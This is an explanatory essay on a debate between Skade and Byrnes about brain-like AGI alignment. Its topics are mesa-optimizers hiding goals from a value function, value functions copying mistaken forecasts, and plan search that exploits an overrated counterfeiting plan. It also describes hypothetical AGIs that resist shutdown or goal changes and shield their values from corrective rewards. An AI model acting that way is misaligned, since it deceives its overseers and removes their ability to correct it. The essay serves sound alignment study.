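Skade argued that even with a correct reward and a value function that matches it, a mesa-optimizer with different goals could form inside the thought generator. It could understand its situation and produce plans that served its own goals but that the value function rated highly. The value function would have little access to the reasoning behind these plans. Skade thought this might be quite likely, because the generator provides the agent's real capability and nobody understands how it works.

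Byrnes considered this an "exotic" failure and thought it unlikely. When programmers design a component as a world model, training searches effectively through plausible world models, but not through the far larger set of programs that includes complete planning agents. A hidden agent would need its own ways to try out plans and learn from the results. The programmers have already built these elsewhere in the system, and training would be a very inefficient way to build them again. Byrnes also thought the problem would be easy to mitigate if it occurred.

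The strength of this reply depends on how narrowly the programmers restrict the component. A large transformer can represent many computations besides a world model, and Leela's policy network learned to look ahead even though its role was to guide a tree search. But the network follows only a few lines of play for a few moves. That is very different from a complete agent that recognizes its situation and hides its goals, so Leela is evidence only against the broadest version of Byrnes's claim.

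Skade conceded that the first version was not concrete enough and proposed a more gradual process that doesn't start with a separate agent. Suppose the agent gets better results when it asks what its goals are and predicts how well each plan would achieve them. The value function learns to favour this kind of thinking. If the generator's predictions are more accurate than the value function's own estimates, the value function may learn to copy them. The generator's representation of the goal would then guide the agent, including in situations where reward had never tested it.

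Training for accuracy could produce this result without any deception. As an illustration, suppose the value function's own judgement of a plan has an error variance of 1, and the generator's forecast has an error variance of 0.1. If the errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average is

$$v = \tfrac{1}{11}\,v_{\text{own}} + \tfrac{10}{11}\,v_{\text{forecast}}$$

This is the best way to combine the two in familiar situations. But if the forecast for an unfamiliar plan is 5 too high, the combined estimate will be about 4.5 too high.

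Byrnes replied that the value function is simpler than this and never hands over control. It roughly adds up a learned weight $w_i$ for each concept in a thought, multiplied by how active the concept is:

$$v = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Byrnes gives the example of a plan to pick the lock on a cabinet and eat the candy inside. The thought generator predicts whether the plan will work, which determines how active the idea of eating candy is. The value function only supplies the appeal of candy. If eating candy has a weight of 5 and the effort counts for −2, a plan that will probably work, with the idea of eating candy active at 0.9, scores 2.5, while one that probably won't, with the idea at 0.2, scores −1.

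The value function scores the agent's thoughts about its own goals in the same way. Byrnes imagined someone who defines their utility as the fraction of the world's shirts that have an odd number of buttons. Nothing connects this goal to past rewards, so the value function gives it no weight and the person does nothing to pursue it.

The value function also keeps learning. When an expected reward doesn't arrive, a simple update moves the estimate toward what happened:

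$$v \leftarrow v + \alpha\,(r - v)$$

With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1, a value estimate of 1 falls to 0.9 after one update with no reward and to 0.35 after ten. Skade accepted that this made one version of the scenario unrealistic, in which the value function keeps assigning high value to skilful planning regardless of the plan's purpose.

Continual learning works well for mistakes that the agent can make repeatedly and notice. It is less reassuring for plans whose results come years later, or for a single irreversible action. The generator can also still strongly influence the agent's choices. In the candy example, even with perfect weights, the agent chooses badly if the generator overstates the chance of success. Byrnes expects a separate learning process to keep the forecasts accurate, so that the appeal of candy can't make the plan seem more likely to work, but that process also needs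 results to learn from.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about what to call the failure. Skade acknowledged that a value function that copies a badly aimed forecast is technically misaligned, which would make this an example of Byrnes's main concern, but found that description odd when another component does most of the optimizing. The description affects where researchers would look for the problem. If they looked only in the value function, they might find a harmless-looking preference for plans with good forecasts and miss the criterion behind those forecasts, which is in the generator.

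The two agree on a more basic difficulty, which is that many different goals fit the rewards an agent receives in training but lead to different choices elsewhere. Byrnes expects a learned value function to predict reward fairly accurately in familiar situations but probably not in unfamiliar ones. Neither has a method for making the value function generalize as intended.

### A working planner with the wrong values

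*My AGI Threat Model*, a 2021 essay by Byrnes, describes his main concern, which does not require a hidden optimizer. In its scenario, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes a catastrophe while its planner works as designed. The planner pursues whatever the value function rates highly, and the value function has learned the wrong things.

Some mismatch between the reward function and the value function is unavoidable because they have different inputs. The reward function receives whatever its programmers connect to it, such as the state of a button. The value function receives concepts from the world model, including ones the reward function can't assess. For example, it can assign a value to the idea of altering the agent's own reward function, even if no reward has ever depended on that idea.

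Even where both functions apply, the rewards may be consistent with several goals. A penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying can produce the same training data. The learning rule may also credit the wrong cause. Byrnes compares this to the time Lisa Feldman Barrett felt butterflies on a date, thought it was love, and later discovered that she had the flu.

New knowledge can change what an existing goal means. An AGI might learn to do what its programmer wants while it still crudely models people as having one consistent set of wishes. Once it understands, perhaps after years of good behaviour, that people's wishes conflict and depend on context, the goal no longer has a clear meaning.

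A small error in training could make the agent dangerous. In one of Byrnes's examples, a programmer wants to solve climate change and wants an AGI to do what the programmer wants. If training succeeds, the AGI works on climate change only because the programmer wants it to, but if training goes slightly wrong, the AGI wants to solve climate change for its own sake. It then has a reason to stop anyone, including the programmer, from shutting it down or changing its goals.

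The same essay weakens Byrnes's reply to Skade about continual learning. In the essay, Byrnes argues that an agent that understands its own motivation would try to protect its current goals from later rewards. People do this when they leave a phone across the room to avoid being tempted to check it. An agent that controlled which rewards it received could prevent the disappointments that would otherwise correct its value function.

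The programmers would still choose the reward function, but nobody knows which one would be safe. Byrnes still calls this an open problem in *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*, an announcement of revisions to a longer series.

In this scenario, the evaluator steers the whole agent because its designers built it to do so. A table of badly learned values could steer the agent just as effectively as a network that searches. An optimizer inside the value function would increase the danger mainly if it applied the wrong values more consistently or in more situations.

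### The counterfeit-money argument

A flawed value function can choose only from the plans it receives. Two participants in another forum discussion disagreed about how much protection this provides. They considered an agent whose trainers want it to earn money, but whose value function scores counterfeit money as highly as real money.

One participant expected a smart agent to exploit the error. An agent that can plan to open a printing shop can also plan to print banknotes. It can do this without having seen a counterfeiting plan, just as Nikola Tesla invented a three-phase motor without having seen one. A smart agent would also compare several plans instead of accepting the first.

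The other participant replied that the plan generator had learned from real cases. Training had reinforced the steps that led to real money, such as looking for available work, and counterfeiting takes different steps. To end up counterfeiting, the agent would have to understand it well enough to plan it, while its value function still did not distinguish counterfeit money from real money. The agent would also have to produce a counterfeiting plan before it settled on an honest one. It could be capable of all this and still not tend to do it.

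The second participant compared the generator to an image model trained on photographs of faces. Suppose someone draws 10,000 images from the model and keeps the five that a face classifier scores highest. The participant bet that all five would still look like faces. Searching all possible images would be much riskier, because some meaningless patterns get extremely high scores. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* argues more broadly that developers don't need an evaluation so robust that a smart agent could safely optimize it directly.

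The strength of this protection depends on how many plans the agent considers. If each proposal has a probability $q$ of being a counterfeiting plan, the chance of at least one among $k$ independent proposals is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

If $q$ is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one counterfeiting plan is about 1% in 100 proposals, 63% in 10,000, and nearly 100% in 100,000. If the value function rates counterfeiting above every honest plan, one such proposal is enough for the agent to choose it. Tree search increases the risk because it concentrates on branches that score well. The protection also weakens if training continues, because a high score trains the generator to propose similar plans more often, unless the real reward exposes the mistake.

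Experiments support parts of both positions. When Hamrick and colleagues made MuZero search without the policy prior, its performance collapsed, which fits the idea that a trained proposer protects the agent from errors in its value function. But Chang and colleagues added a three-step search to MR.Q, and that was enough to find actions that the value function overrated.

The protection and the problem with action B both arise because a low prior keeps a plan out of the search, whether the plan is a brilliant sacrifice or a counterfeiting scheme. If developers widen the search to reduce the proposer's influence, the value function's mistakes have more effect on which plan the agent chooses.

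### How much of the debate have experiments tested?

Researchers have not directly tested whether a value function can learn to copy a planner's evaluations, but two systems offer indirect evidence. The Sokoban agent's value output probably depends on the network's plan instead of evaluating it independently. That output only helps train the agent and doesn't choose its moves, so copying the plan gives the planner no extra power in this agent. Thinker's policy usually follows the returns that its world model computes. Copying isn't inevitable, since AlphaZero's policy and value outputs can contradict each other in solved games.

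Researchers could test this directly by giving a value network a planner's forecast as an extra input and training the two together. They could then alter the forecast in familiar and unfamiliar situations. If the value estimate followed the altered forecast even when the rest of the input contradicted it, the network would have learned the kind of deference Skade describes. Further training on real rewards would show how quickly the network stopped relying on a bad forecast, which is the correction Byrnes expects.

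Byrnes's claim that a world model is unlikely to develop into a planning agent is also largely untested. The studies of Leela examined a policy network, and the Sokoban agents had no separate world model. Researchers have decoded board positions from MuZero's latent states but have not looked in its dynamics network for plans or for a criterion that ranks them.

Skade's first argument requires a component that models another component and selects outputs to mislead it. No experiment in these systems has found one. To show that one exists, researchers would have to find a representation of the value function's likely response inside the generator, and show that changing this representation alters which plans the generator proposes. Errors that happen to fool the value function would not be enough evidence.
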